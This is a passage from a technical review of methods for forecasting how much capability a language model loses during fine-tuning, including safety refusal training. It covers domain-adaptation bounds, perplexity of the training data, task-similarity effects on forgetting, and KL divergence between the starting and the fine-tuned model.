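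The divergence also compares only inputs. Xie's team made DirectRefusal much less damaging by rewriting only its responses, but the divergence between the safety prompts and the test questions is the same for both versions. One could treat each token as a separate prediction, with the response so far as part of the input. The wording of the responses would then affect the divergence, but it would probably still be close to its maximum for both versions.

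In ordinary domain adaptation, $\lambda$ is unknown because the target data has no labels. Developers who fine-tune a model do have labels, since their benchmarks come with answers. But $\lambda$ also depends on the best joint model, and the obvious way to estimate it is a trial run that trains a model on both kinds of data. For large models $\lambda$ is probably small, because many existing models both refuse harmful requests and solve mathematics problems. A small $\lambda$ does little to make the bound useful while the divergence stays close to 2.

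An upper bound can also be far above the actual error, even in easier settings. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 papers with domain adaptation bounds, none of which had computed its full bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks that classify digit images and X-rays. All four exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate, so they were uninformative. Some became informative when the researchers split the training data and measured how far the final weights were from those of a partly trained network. A forecaster can't use that distance because it can be measured only after training.

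More recent bounds have similar terms. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) derives one for LoRA fine-tuning of models that handle images and text. This bound contains the H∆H-divergence and $\lambda$, plus the squared size of the trained LoRA matrices, which is also unknown before training.

### Matched representations with a large error

A low divergence does not guarantee a low error either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain.

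Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But the correct label is now 1 above 1/2 in the source and 1 below 1/2 in the target. Any classifier's output at a given point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain. Its source and target errors add up to 1, so a source error of 0.05 means a target error of 0.95.

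Ben-David's theorem still holds because $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1. But the divergence for classifiers that pick out an interval has fallen from 2 to 0, so anyone who looked only at the divergence would expect an improvement.

Safety training has a similar problem with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They resemble harmful requests, but the model should answer them instead of refusing.

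Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for any model that computes a representation $Z$ of the input and predicts the label $Y$ from it. Their measure builds on the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Let $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ be its square root, which lies between 0 and 1. If the label distributions of the two domains are at least as far apart as the representations, then

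$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\bigr)^2.$$

If every source prompt calls for a refusal and every target prompt for an answer, the first distance is 1. A model whose representations had the same distribution in both domains would then have a joint error of at least 0.5. Its actual joint error would be 1, so this bound is loose too. To refuse harmful requests and still solve mathematics problems, a model must represent them differently. Developers should therefore want this separation, even though it makes Ben-David's bound uninformative.

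Zhao's team saw the effect in practice when they trained networks to make the representations of two sets of digit images indistinguishable. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source set kept improving.

### What the theory offers a designer

Later theorists replaced the H∆H-divergence with measures that fit the learning problem more closely. Mansour and colleagues introduced the discrepancy distance in *Domain Adaptation* (2009). It replaces the count of disagreements with a loss function $\ell$:

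$$\mathrm{disc}_\ell(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_S\,\ell(h'(x),h(x)) - \mathbb{E}_T\,\ell(h'(x),h(x))\bigr|.$$

When the loss counts errors, the discrepancy is half the H∆H-divergence. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which the discrepancy bound is tighter than Ben-David's, such as when the same classifier is best in both domains. But the discrepancy bound requires a loss that is bounded and symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and the log loss used to train language models has none of these properties.

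Another measure takes the correct labels into account. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013) compares a classifier's average loss in the two domains and takes the largest gap over the whole class. This measure would detect the reversed labels in Zhao's example, but it would still equal 1 in the refusal example because the class contains the model that refuses everything.

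The most promising change for fine-tuning is to tie the measure to one particular model. Put the starting model $h_0$ in place of $h^*$ in the first two steps of Ben-David's proof, and let $h_1$ be the fine-tuned model. The result is

$$\varepsilon_T(h_1) - \varepsilon_T(h_0) \le \varepsilon_S(h_1,h_0) + \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\varepsilon_T(h,h_0) - \varepsilon_S(h,h_0)\bigr|.$$

The left side is the capability loss itself, and $\lambda$ no longer appears. The first term on the right is the share of alignment prompts on which training changes the model's decision. It is small when most of the training targets match what the model already does, which fits Huang's conjecture.

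The second term still equals 1 as long as $\mathcal{H}$ includes a model that copies $h_0$ on the alignment prompts and contradicts it on every old task. The obvious remedy is to restrict $\mathcal{H}$ to models the run could plausibly reach. Some theorists have proposed "localized" discrepancies, computed over a subset of promising classifiers, but Breitholtz and Johansson regard these as intractable because the subset is hard to find. For fine-tuning, working out which models a run can reach is most of the forecasting problem.

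The theory is more useful for deciding what to mix into the training data. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that puts a weight $\alpha$ on target error and $1-\alpha$ on source error. With $\varepsilon_\alpha$ for the weighted error,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_\alpha(h) + (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda\right).$$

In the worked example, the last bracket is 0.92. Giving old tasks half the weight cuts the penalty to 0.46, and nine-tenths cuts it to 0.09. This is consistent with the benefit Ouyang's team saw from mixing pretraining text into PPO. We can't use the bound to determine what proportion is enough, though, because the true penalty may be far smaller than these values.

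*Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) uses a bound to design fine-tuning on many domains. Its method weighs differences in token frequencies against overlap in vocabulary and average embeddings, then groups the domains to minimise the bound. A method like this only needs to rank the possible groupings sensibly, which is a much weaker requirement than forecasting the error accurately.

### Text divergences as predictors of performance drop

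A divergence that gives a useless bound might still correlate with the loss. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested this for 12 measures. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one domain and tested it on others, for 130 combinations in all. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, recognising names and classifying sentiment. These are the correlations between some of the measures and the drop in performance:

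| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| JS divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Classifier that separates the domains | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, best kernel for names | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The fourth row shows the practical estimate of divergence from Ben-David's work. It did reasonably well on each task, but the JS divergence did about as well and requires only word counts. No measure was best on all three tasks. Even the best measure for each task, chosen after the fact, accounts for only about 23%, 25% and 51% of the variation in the drop.

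These experiments measure transfer, not forgetting. DistilBERT had never been trained for the task in the target domain, so it had no earlier score there to lose. The drop is the difference between its scores in the two domains, and it may exist partly because the target domain is harder.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates these effects by using two baselines: the model's score in its own source domain and the score of a model trained in the target domain. Divergence predicted the drop from the target baseline better than it predicted the drop from the source baseline, which depended more on how hard each domain was. This is mildly encouraging because capability loss is also a difference between two scores on the same target task.

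Even so, the correlations may not carry over to safety data. Kashyap's experiments used domains such as emails, reviews and weblogs, which overlap a good deal. A correlation across overlapping domains gives little information about datasets that are all almost completely separable from the old tasks.

### Similar tasks can interfere more than different ones

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found exceptions to the assumption behind distance-based forecasts, that more distant data cause more forgetting. They trained image classifiers on one task and then another. When the first task was to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, a second task with objects caused less forgetting than one with animals. But when the first task had four categories, two animals and two objects, a second task with objects caused more forgetting of the object categories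 than of the animal ones.

Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned as well as on the images. Training only on objects does not push a network to represent animals differently. A network that has learned to tell the two apart uses separate features for them, so later training on objects leaves the animal features mostly unchanged.

They made this precise with a model in which the features $g_\mu$ stay fixed after the first task and only the last layer keeps learning. One step on the second task's data $(x',y')$ changes the output for an old input $x$ by

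$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L(f(x'),y')}{\partial f}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x').$$

If the old and new inputs share no features, $\Theta$ is zero and the network forgets nothing. If the two tasks are identical, the second run only continues training on the first task. Forgetting is worst in between, where the inputs share features but the correct outputs differ. Adding a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which encourages the network to represent new images differently, reduced forgetting.

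Later work found the same peak in other models. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) studies it in two-layer networks that learn from a fixed "teacher" network. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) proposes that a network can learn the new task by reusing hidden units that already serve the old one or by activating spare ones. It attributes the peak to a poor balance between the two at intermediate task similarity.

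Forgetting doesn't always peak at intermediate task similarity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for worst-case expected forgetting in two linear regression tasks. The second task rotates the first one's inputs in a random share $\alpha$ of all dimensions, so a larger $\alpha$ means less similar tasks. With far more parameters than the data require, forgetting is proportional to $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ and highest at $\alpha = 0.5$. With only just enough parameters to fit the data, it is proportional to $\alpha$, so the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting. Forgetting also rose steadily as the tasks shared fewer classes in the experiments of *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026).

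It is unclear which pattern applies to fine-tuning a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters has far more parameters than it needs to fit 1,000 refusals, but its abilities come from pretraining on a vast amount of text. There is some evidence that overlap does harm. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) ranked the questions whose gradients opposed those of the new training data by the strength of the opposition. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 137 of the forgotten questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test, came from the most strongly opposed third and 4 from the least opposed third. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training also generally held up less well when later fine-tuning data resembled the safety data.

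Overlap could also explain why DirectRefusal damages mathematical reasoning so much. Its prompts have almost nothing in common with competition problems, but a reasoning model begins its response to both by writing a chain of thought. If the model uses the same features to start that chain whatever the topic, training it to write one fixed sentence at that point would interfere with its reasoning about mathematics. A classifier that compares only the prompts would miss this overlap. Comparing the model's activations at the first token of each response might reveal it before training.

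## The likelihood of the training data under the starting model

Unlike a distance between prompts, perplexity takes the responses into account. If Huang's conjecture is right, data with low perplexity should cost less capability.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Perplexity averages over the response tokens, so a single unlikely token can dominate it in a short response. If a response has four tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If one token has a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to 5.3, and that token accounts for 69% of the total loss. In a 100-token response, the same unlikely token would raise the perplexity only from 2 to 2.08.

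The method of averaging over a dataset also affects perplexity. Two responses of equal length with perplexities of 2 and 8 have a mean perplexity of 5, but averaging their losses and then taking the exponential gives 4. This makes perplexities from different papers hard to compare.

### Why unlikely tokens might cause forgetting

The usual argument is that unlikely tokens have large losses, which tend to produce large gradients. Large gradients move the weights further, which can disturb other abilities.

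Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, turn this argument into a theorem. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $L$ the average loss on the batch of examples used for the current step, and $\Delta L_{\text{old}}$ the rise in loss on old tasks caused by that step. If the inputs, the weights and the derivatives of the activation functions stay within fixed limits, there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that

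$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. A Taylor expansion shows that one gradient step changes the log-probability of any old answer by at most a constant times $\eta\lVert g\rVert$, plus a term in $\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient on the new batch.
2. For each token, the gradient is the difference $p - q$ between the predicted and the target distribution, multiplied by a matrix of bounded size.
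3. Pinsker's inequality limits the length of $p - q$ to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$, and the KL divergence is never larger than the loss. So $\lVert g\rVert$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$.

At small learning rates the first term dominates, so a batch with four times the loss has twice the bound. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so at the first step, data with a perplexity of 4.83 has a bound about 3.3 times as high as data with a perplexity of 1.16.

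The theorem gives only an upper limit, and Prashant's team do not try to show that it is tight. It is loose for surprising text, because the length of $p - q$ never exceeds $\sqrt2$, while $\sqrt{2L}$ passes that value once the loss reaches 1 (a perplexity of 2.7). Above that point, the loss keeps growing but the gradient at the model's output hardly does. When a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its loss rises nearly sevenfold, but the gradient on its own output score only about doubles.

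The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning runs use AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a dataset with larger gradients throughout doesn't necessarily produce larger steps. Prashant's team trained Qwen3-4B on facts about fictional authors and found that limiting the gradient norm to a hundredth of its usual maximum reduced the average drop in scores on other tests only from 9.6 points to 8.3. Gradient size apparently explains little of the forgetting in that run.

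The third step is also weak because it replaces the KL divergence with the loss, which includes the entropy of the target distribution (the uncertainty in the data itself). If the data are unfiltered samples from the model, then $q = p$ and the average gradient is zero, but the average loss is not. Perplexity therefore partly reflects uncertainty that has no systematic effect on the weights.

Suppose the starting model gives a target token a probability of 0.01. It might have spread its probability evenly over 100 acceptable words, or it might have put 0.99 on one other word. Both cases add 4.6 to the loss, but only the second contradicts a confident prediction. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most of the damage from SFT to tokens of the second kind, which form a distinct cluster in SFT data and are largely absent from the model's own responses. Counting these tokens before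 training would take no more compute than calculating perplexity, because the same forward pass provides the entropy.

### Perplexity across ten datasets

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, ran the largest test of perplexity as a predictor, but they mainly studied benchmark gains. They fine-tuned 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, completing 1,059 of the 1,070 runs they launched. The ten datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. In the main comparison, they trained each model on 1,000 examples from each dataset and reported results on 12 benchmarks for ten of the models.

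Lower perplexity under the base model was associated with larger gains for many of the models and benchmarks. The average length of the examples correlated only modestly with the gains. Semantic similarity between the training data and the benchmark, measured with BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.11 with the gains, which was not statistically significant. Topic still mattered in some cases, since mathematics data helped most on mathematics tests.

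Fine-tuning on FLAN lowered scores on most benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, a factual test that is also one of FLAN's sources. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and UltraChat, two general instruction datasets, improved most scores.

Ten datasets are too few to establish that perplexity causes these differences. For a single model and benchmark, a correlation based on ten points must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Ten models and 12 benchmarks give 120 such correlations, and about six would reach that level by chance if perplexity had no effect.

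Perplexity is also confounded with the format and source of the data. Three of the ten datasets are subsets of FLAN, and examples in its knowledge subset average 22 words, compared with 397 in UltraChat. Bare answers probably have high perplexity because a few surprising tokens make up the whole response. They also teach the model to answer without showing its reasoning, which would lower some scores regardless of perplexity. If the FLAN subsets are the least likely data under most models, three closely related datasets could produce much of the correlation.

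Comparing LIMA with UltraChat helps rule out length as the explanation for differences in gains. LIMA, written mostly by people, averages 392 words per example, almost the same as UltraChat, which ChatGPT generated, yet UltraChat produced larger gains. UltraChat may have lower perplexity, which could explain the difference, but so could its style or range of topics.

The starting models in this experiment had no instruction tuning, so part of each gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from learning the format, and it has more existing ability that fine-tuning could damage.

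### Changing the responses and keeping the problems

Experiments that pair the same problems with different responses provide better evidence. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models on MBPP (short Python exercises) or MATH (competition problems), using LoRA throughout. The researchers compared the datasets' original solutions with two kinds of model-written text. For "self-output", the model being trained answered each problem up to 32 times, and the researchers kept correct answers. For "rephrase", the model restated the original solution.

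They then measured the average change on four other tests. For a model trained on MBPP, these were MATH, GSM8K, science questions and database queries. For a model trained on MATH, MBPP took the place of MATH. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with changes as percentages of the original score, not points:

| Problems | Responses | Mean perplexity | Change on other tests | Change on the trained task |
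|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Original solutions | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| MBPP | Rephrased | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| MBPP | Self-output | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% |
| MATH | Original solutions | 2.45 | −14.1% | −17.8% |
| MATH | Rephrased | 2.11 | −1.1% | +4.8% |
| MATH | Self-output | 1.34 | +0.3% | +9.6% |

Ranking the six datasets by perplexity puts them in the same order as ranking them by their effect on other tests, except for one pair, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. But perplexity predicts the size of the loss poorly. The original and rephrased MATH solutions have similar mean perplexity, yet training on one caused a 14.1% loss and training on the other caused a 1.1% loss. The perplexity of the rephrased solutions has a variance of 9.28, so a few very unlikely responses may have inflated their mean.

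The results for Gemma 2 2B are less consistent. The original solutions again caused the largest losses, 38.2% for MBPP and 36.7% for MATH. But the model lost 8.1% after training on its own MBPP answers and only 3.2% after training on rephrased ones.

Training on the original solutions also made both models worse at the task itself. Llama's MATH score fell by 17.8%, so the model did not simply gain one skill at the expense of others. The original solutions may have taught a terser way of working that lowered scores across tasks.

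Wu and colleagues tested the role of unlikely tokens by training on the original solutions but excluding from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which removed 20% to 24% of the tokens. The model still read these tokens as context but did not learn to produce them. The drop in Llama's scores on other tests shrank to 0.2% for MBPP and 0.3% for MATH, and its scores on the trained tasks rose by 3.2% and 6.4%. The source and wording of the solutions were unchanged, so the damage must have come largely from training on the unlikely tokens. Wu's team attribute the benefit to smaller changes in the weights, which suggests that perplexity predicts forgetting partly because it predicts how much the weights will change.

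Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, compared three kinds of response to new mathematics problems. One dataset contained only the answers. Another added reasoning by GPT-4o. For the third, they trained a copy of the starting model with reinforcement learning and collected its correct responses, or rollouts. They then used each dataset for SFT on the original model. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions:

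| Training data | New problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| Answers only | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o reasoning | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| Rollouts | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 80.0 |

The model learned more from the rollouts than from GPT-4o's reasoning and lost almost nothing on the older tests. The rollouts also had lower perplexity under the starting model. The difference was smaller with the 3-billion-parameter version, where training on GPT-4o's reasoning left the average of the three older tests unchanged and training on the rollouts raised it by 4 points.

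The same order appeared when Zhang and colleagues taught vision-language models to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task on which the starting models scored zero. On a test of locating objects in images, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 before training, 81.4 after training on rollouts, 52.5 after training on GPT-4o's reasoning and 32.9 after training on answers only. Some of the loss came from a change of format, as the model trained on answers only often replied with a list of numbers instead of a labelled box.

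The rollouts came from a model that had learned the task, but their likelihood under the starting model is a more plausible reason that they were better training data. To test whether the first model's skill mattered, Zhang's team collected reasoning from a copy that had trained for only one epoch and solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, then attached the correct answers. The starting model learned the puzzles about as well from this text as from the original rollouts, and it kept its older abilities about as well. Most of this reasoning had presumably led to wrong answers, so its quality cannot explain the result.

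Zhang's team base their theoretical account on a symmetry. The inner product of two examples' gradients is the same in either order, so a small training step on either example affects the other equally. They reason that pretraining on old knowledge made the rollouts likely, so training on the rollouts should support the old knowledge in return. This is suggestive, but the symmetry applies to single steps from the same weights, while pretraining takes a vast number of steps. A low perplexity also shows only that pretraining as a whole made the text likely, and the ability at risk may have contributed nothing to that.

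Researchers can also vary likelihood by keeping the fine-tuning data fixed and changing the starting model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining that includes a small share of the later fine-tuning domain. Before fine-tuning, the two kinds of model had similar loss on general text, but those with early exposure had lower loss on the domain data. During fine-tuning, they needed less adaptation and forgot less general knowledge. This supports the prediction from perplexity, although the early exposure may also have changed how the models store knowledge.

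### The likelihood of what the model should keep

All of these measurements concern the new training data. A forecaster can also measure the likelihood of the material the model should retain, and this might show which parts of it are most at risk.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this on OLMo-2-7B, which has public base and SFT versions. They fine-tuned the SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry text. Before and after, they measured its loss on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, the instruction data used in the earlier SFT. The loss rose least on examples that were most likely under the base model, and rose steadily more as that likelihood fell.

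The relevant likelihood here comes from the base model, not from the starting model of the chemistry run. Feng and colleagues found that, among examples with similar loss under the starting model, familiar ones were forgotten about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, a difference that the starting model's perplexity would not have shown. The pattern also held within individual sources in the Tülu 3 mixture, so it does not merely reflect differences between types of data such as code and chat.

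Familiarity may protect an example, or further training may mostly erase what the model learned last. The second explanation is possible because, if two examples have the same loss after SFT, the one with the higher loss before SFT must have improved more during SFT, so more of what the model learned about it is recent. A forecast can use this result under either explanation, as long as the base model is available.

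Feng's team also have causal evidence from small models. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models with or without some of the later post-training data, then trained both kinds on that data until the loss stopped improving. Both reached nearly the same loss, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen the data during pretraining retained more of what they had learned from it. An evaluation just before the chemistry fine-tuning would not have revealed this difference.

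Familiarity does not always predict forgetting. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked 43 facts linking gene-related terms to their identifiers. The model knew all 43 before fine-tuning and lost 24 of them. Neither its latent knowledge of a fact nor the term's popularity in a text corpus significantly predicted which facts it lost. With only 43 facts, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, but a fourfold difference in risk probably would not. The two experiments also count forgetting differently, which matters because a fact can become much less likely under the model without the model's answer changing.

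### What perplexity leaves out

Data that is very likely under the model may teach it little. At the extreme, a perplexity of 1, the loss and its gradient are zero, so training changes nothing. Wu's masking method worked on MATH and MBPP because the starting models could already solve many of the problems. Prashant and colleagues applied it to the fictional authors, of whom Qwen3-4B could have had no prior knowledge. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%. Masking the unlikely tokens prevented forgetting because the model learned almost nothing, with accuracy reaching only 53.8%.

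Safety data could have the same problem. If a model complies with a harmful request, it gives low probability to the opening words of a refusal, which are the words it needs to learn. Masking those words, or dropping the examples with the highest perplexity, would preserve capability by removing the safety training. Rewriting a refusal in the model's own words, as Xie's team did, can remove at most the perplexity that comes from its phrasing.

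Perplexity before training also does not reflect the length of the run. It is the same whether the model will train on the dataset for one epoch or ten, and about the same for 1,000 typical examples as for 20,000. Summing Prashant's bound over a whole run requires the loss at every step, but only the first loss is known in advance. Even if two datasets start with the same perplexity, a stock refusal repeated in every example soon becomes likely, while unrelated facts can stay unlikely for much longer.

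The learning rate also matters, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds a critical rate above which severe losses begin. Prashant's team used their bound to design FINCH, a schedule that sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current loss. With FINCH, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% accuracy on the fictional authors and gained 0.1 points on the other tests, whereas it had lost 9.6 points on those tests with ordinary SFT. Both runs used the same text and starting model, so the perplexity was also the same.

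A single perplexity value also cannot show which ability will suffer. After ordinary SFT on the fictional authors, Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on MMLU and 9.4 on IFEval. Llama-3-8B lost about as much on average, but its losses were 3.6 points on MMLU and 21.7 on IFEval. The abilities affected also vary between datasets. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that general post-training data caused slightly more forgetting than legal data in mathematics and reasoning, but less in handling differently worded prompts. Any single ranking of those two datasets by perplexity would be wrong for one of the abilities.

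## Divergence between the starting and the fine-tuned model

Perplexity describes the training data before the run, while divergence measures how much the model's outputs have changed after it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting rises with the KL divergence between the starting and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. Using these prompts is convenient because a language model has too many old abilities to test them all. But the divergence can be measured only after training, so a forecaster needs to know how much of it the data already determine.

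### Forgetting plotted against KL

Shenfeld's team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. The reward depended only on correctness, with no KL penalty. The SFT data for mathematics and chemistry had one correct response per prompt, from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o respectively. The team also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

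Researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, then compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older language benchmarks nearly unchanged. With SFT, those scores fell as accuracy on the new task rose, most steeply for mathematics. Since a lower score may only reflect a change of format, they also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity to the starting model's representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

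Training large models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test case, ParityMNIST. They first trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any even digit is a correct label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Since each digit image has five correct labels, many output distributions are equally accurate. One SFT dataset labelled every even number 0 and every odd number 1, while another used 0 and 4 for even numbers and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

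When the team plotted forgetting against KL, all the training methods fell on the same curve. For several measures of change, the table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for. Here $p$ is the starting model and $q$ the fine-tuned one.

| Measure of change | R² in the small network |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.93 |
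| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, the fit with $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ had an R² of 0.71. The team attributes the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

These curves were fitted to the same runs they describe, and the roughly 500 points per method in the small network are not all independent, because they include checkpoints from the same run. KL and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues or the learning rate rises, so they would probably correlate even if the choice of data made no difference. The two sets of SFT labels are better evidence, because they had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but lay on the same curve of forgetting against KL.

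The experiment most useful for forecasting changed only the labels. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the label distribution that always has the right parity and is otherwise as close as possible to the starting model's output. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Constructing the labels required only the starting model and the correct answers, so in this case the team could identify the least damaging dataset before training. They also ran SFT on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and this matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

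### What can be calculated before training

Suppose a dataset has one fixed response $y$ for each prompt $x$, and the model learns it perfectly. The fine-tuned model then gives $y$ a probability of 1, and only one term of the KL divergence remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 1\cdot\log\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)} = -\log p(y\mid x) = T\log\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x).$$

This is the response's negative log-likelihood under the starting model, which a forward pass computes. It is also the KL divergence from the data to the starting model.

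For example, take a prompt with three possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the last two are correct. The closest correct distribution keeps their 3 to 1 ratio, giving them 0.75 and 0.25, and its distance from the starting model is

$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \log 2.5 = 0.92 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the third answer is just as accurate, but its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats. The identity from Lee's team splits this into 0.92 nats that no correct dataset can avoid and 1.39 nats that come from always giving the less likely answer.

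Shenfeld's best predictor was KL in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, which measures how unlikely the starting model's answers have become. For a model that has learned perfectly, it is infinite, because the wrong answer's probability has fallen from 0.6 to zero. In practice, the wrong answer keeps some probability, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ depends heavily on how much. If the fine-tuned model is correct 99% of the time and keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the two correct answers, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 2.09 nats, but at 99.9% it is 3.47. A model that gives the third answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1% is also 99% correct, but its $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 3.25.

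*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the closest distribution with a given success rate is the same in both directions of the KL divergence, so the preference for likely answers holds in both. However, the size of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ depends on how far training suppresses the old answers, which the dataset does not determine.

Response length is another difficulty, because negative log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, whereas perplexity uses the average. A 10-token refusal with a perplexity of 8 has a negative log-likelihood of 21 nats under the starting model, while a 500-token response with a perplexity of 1.5 has one of 203 nats. Ranking by total KL would therefore make the long response look far more damaging, whereas ranking by perplexity would make the refusal look worse. Huang's results favour the average, since SafeChain's long reasoning did much less damage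 than DirectRefusal's single sentence.

On-policy training has no fixed responses to score in advance, but a forecaster can sample responses from the starting model and measure the share $\alpha$ that would be rewarded as successful. By Lee's identity, the closest model that always succeeds has a divergence of $-\log\alpha$ from the starting model, or 4.6 nats if only 1% of the samples succeed. Training may move the model further than this minimum, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not report whether the minimum predicts forgetting.

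### Why on-policy training forgets less

The same example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep the fine-tuned model close to the starting model. The model samples answers and receives a reward only for the correct ones. The rewarded answers still occur in a ratio of 3 to 1, so they follow the correct distribution closest to the starting model, and the update moves the model toward that distribution. SFT instead moves the model toward whichever correct answer the dataset contains.

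Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the on-policy step leads to the correct policy (distribution over responses) closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that each update is almost exact and that the policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions. The policies a neural network can represent generally do not form such a family. The theorem therefore explains why on-policy training tends toward the closest correct policy, but does not guarantee that any real run will end there.

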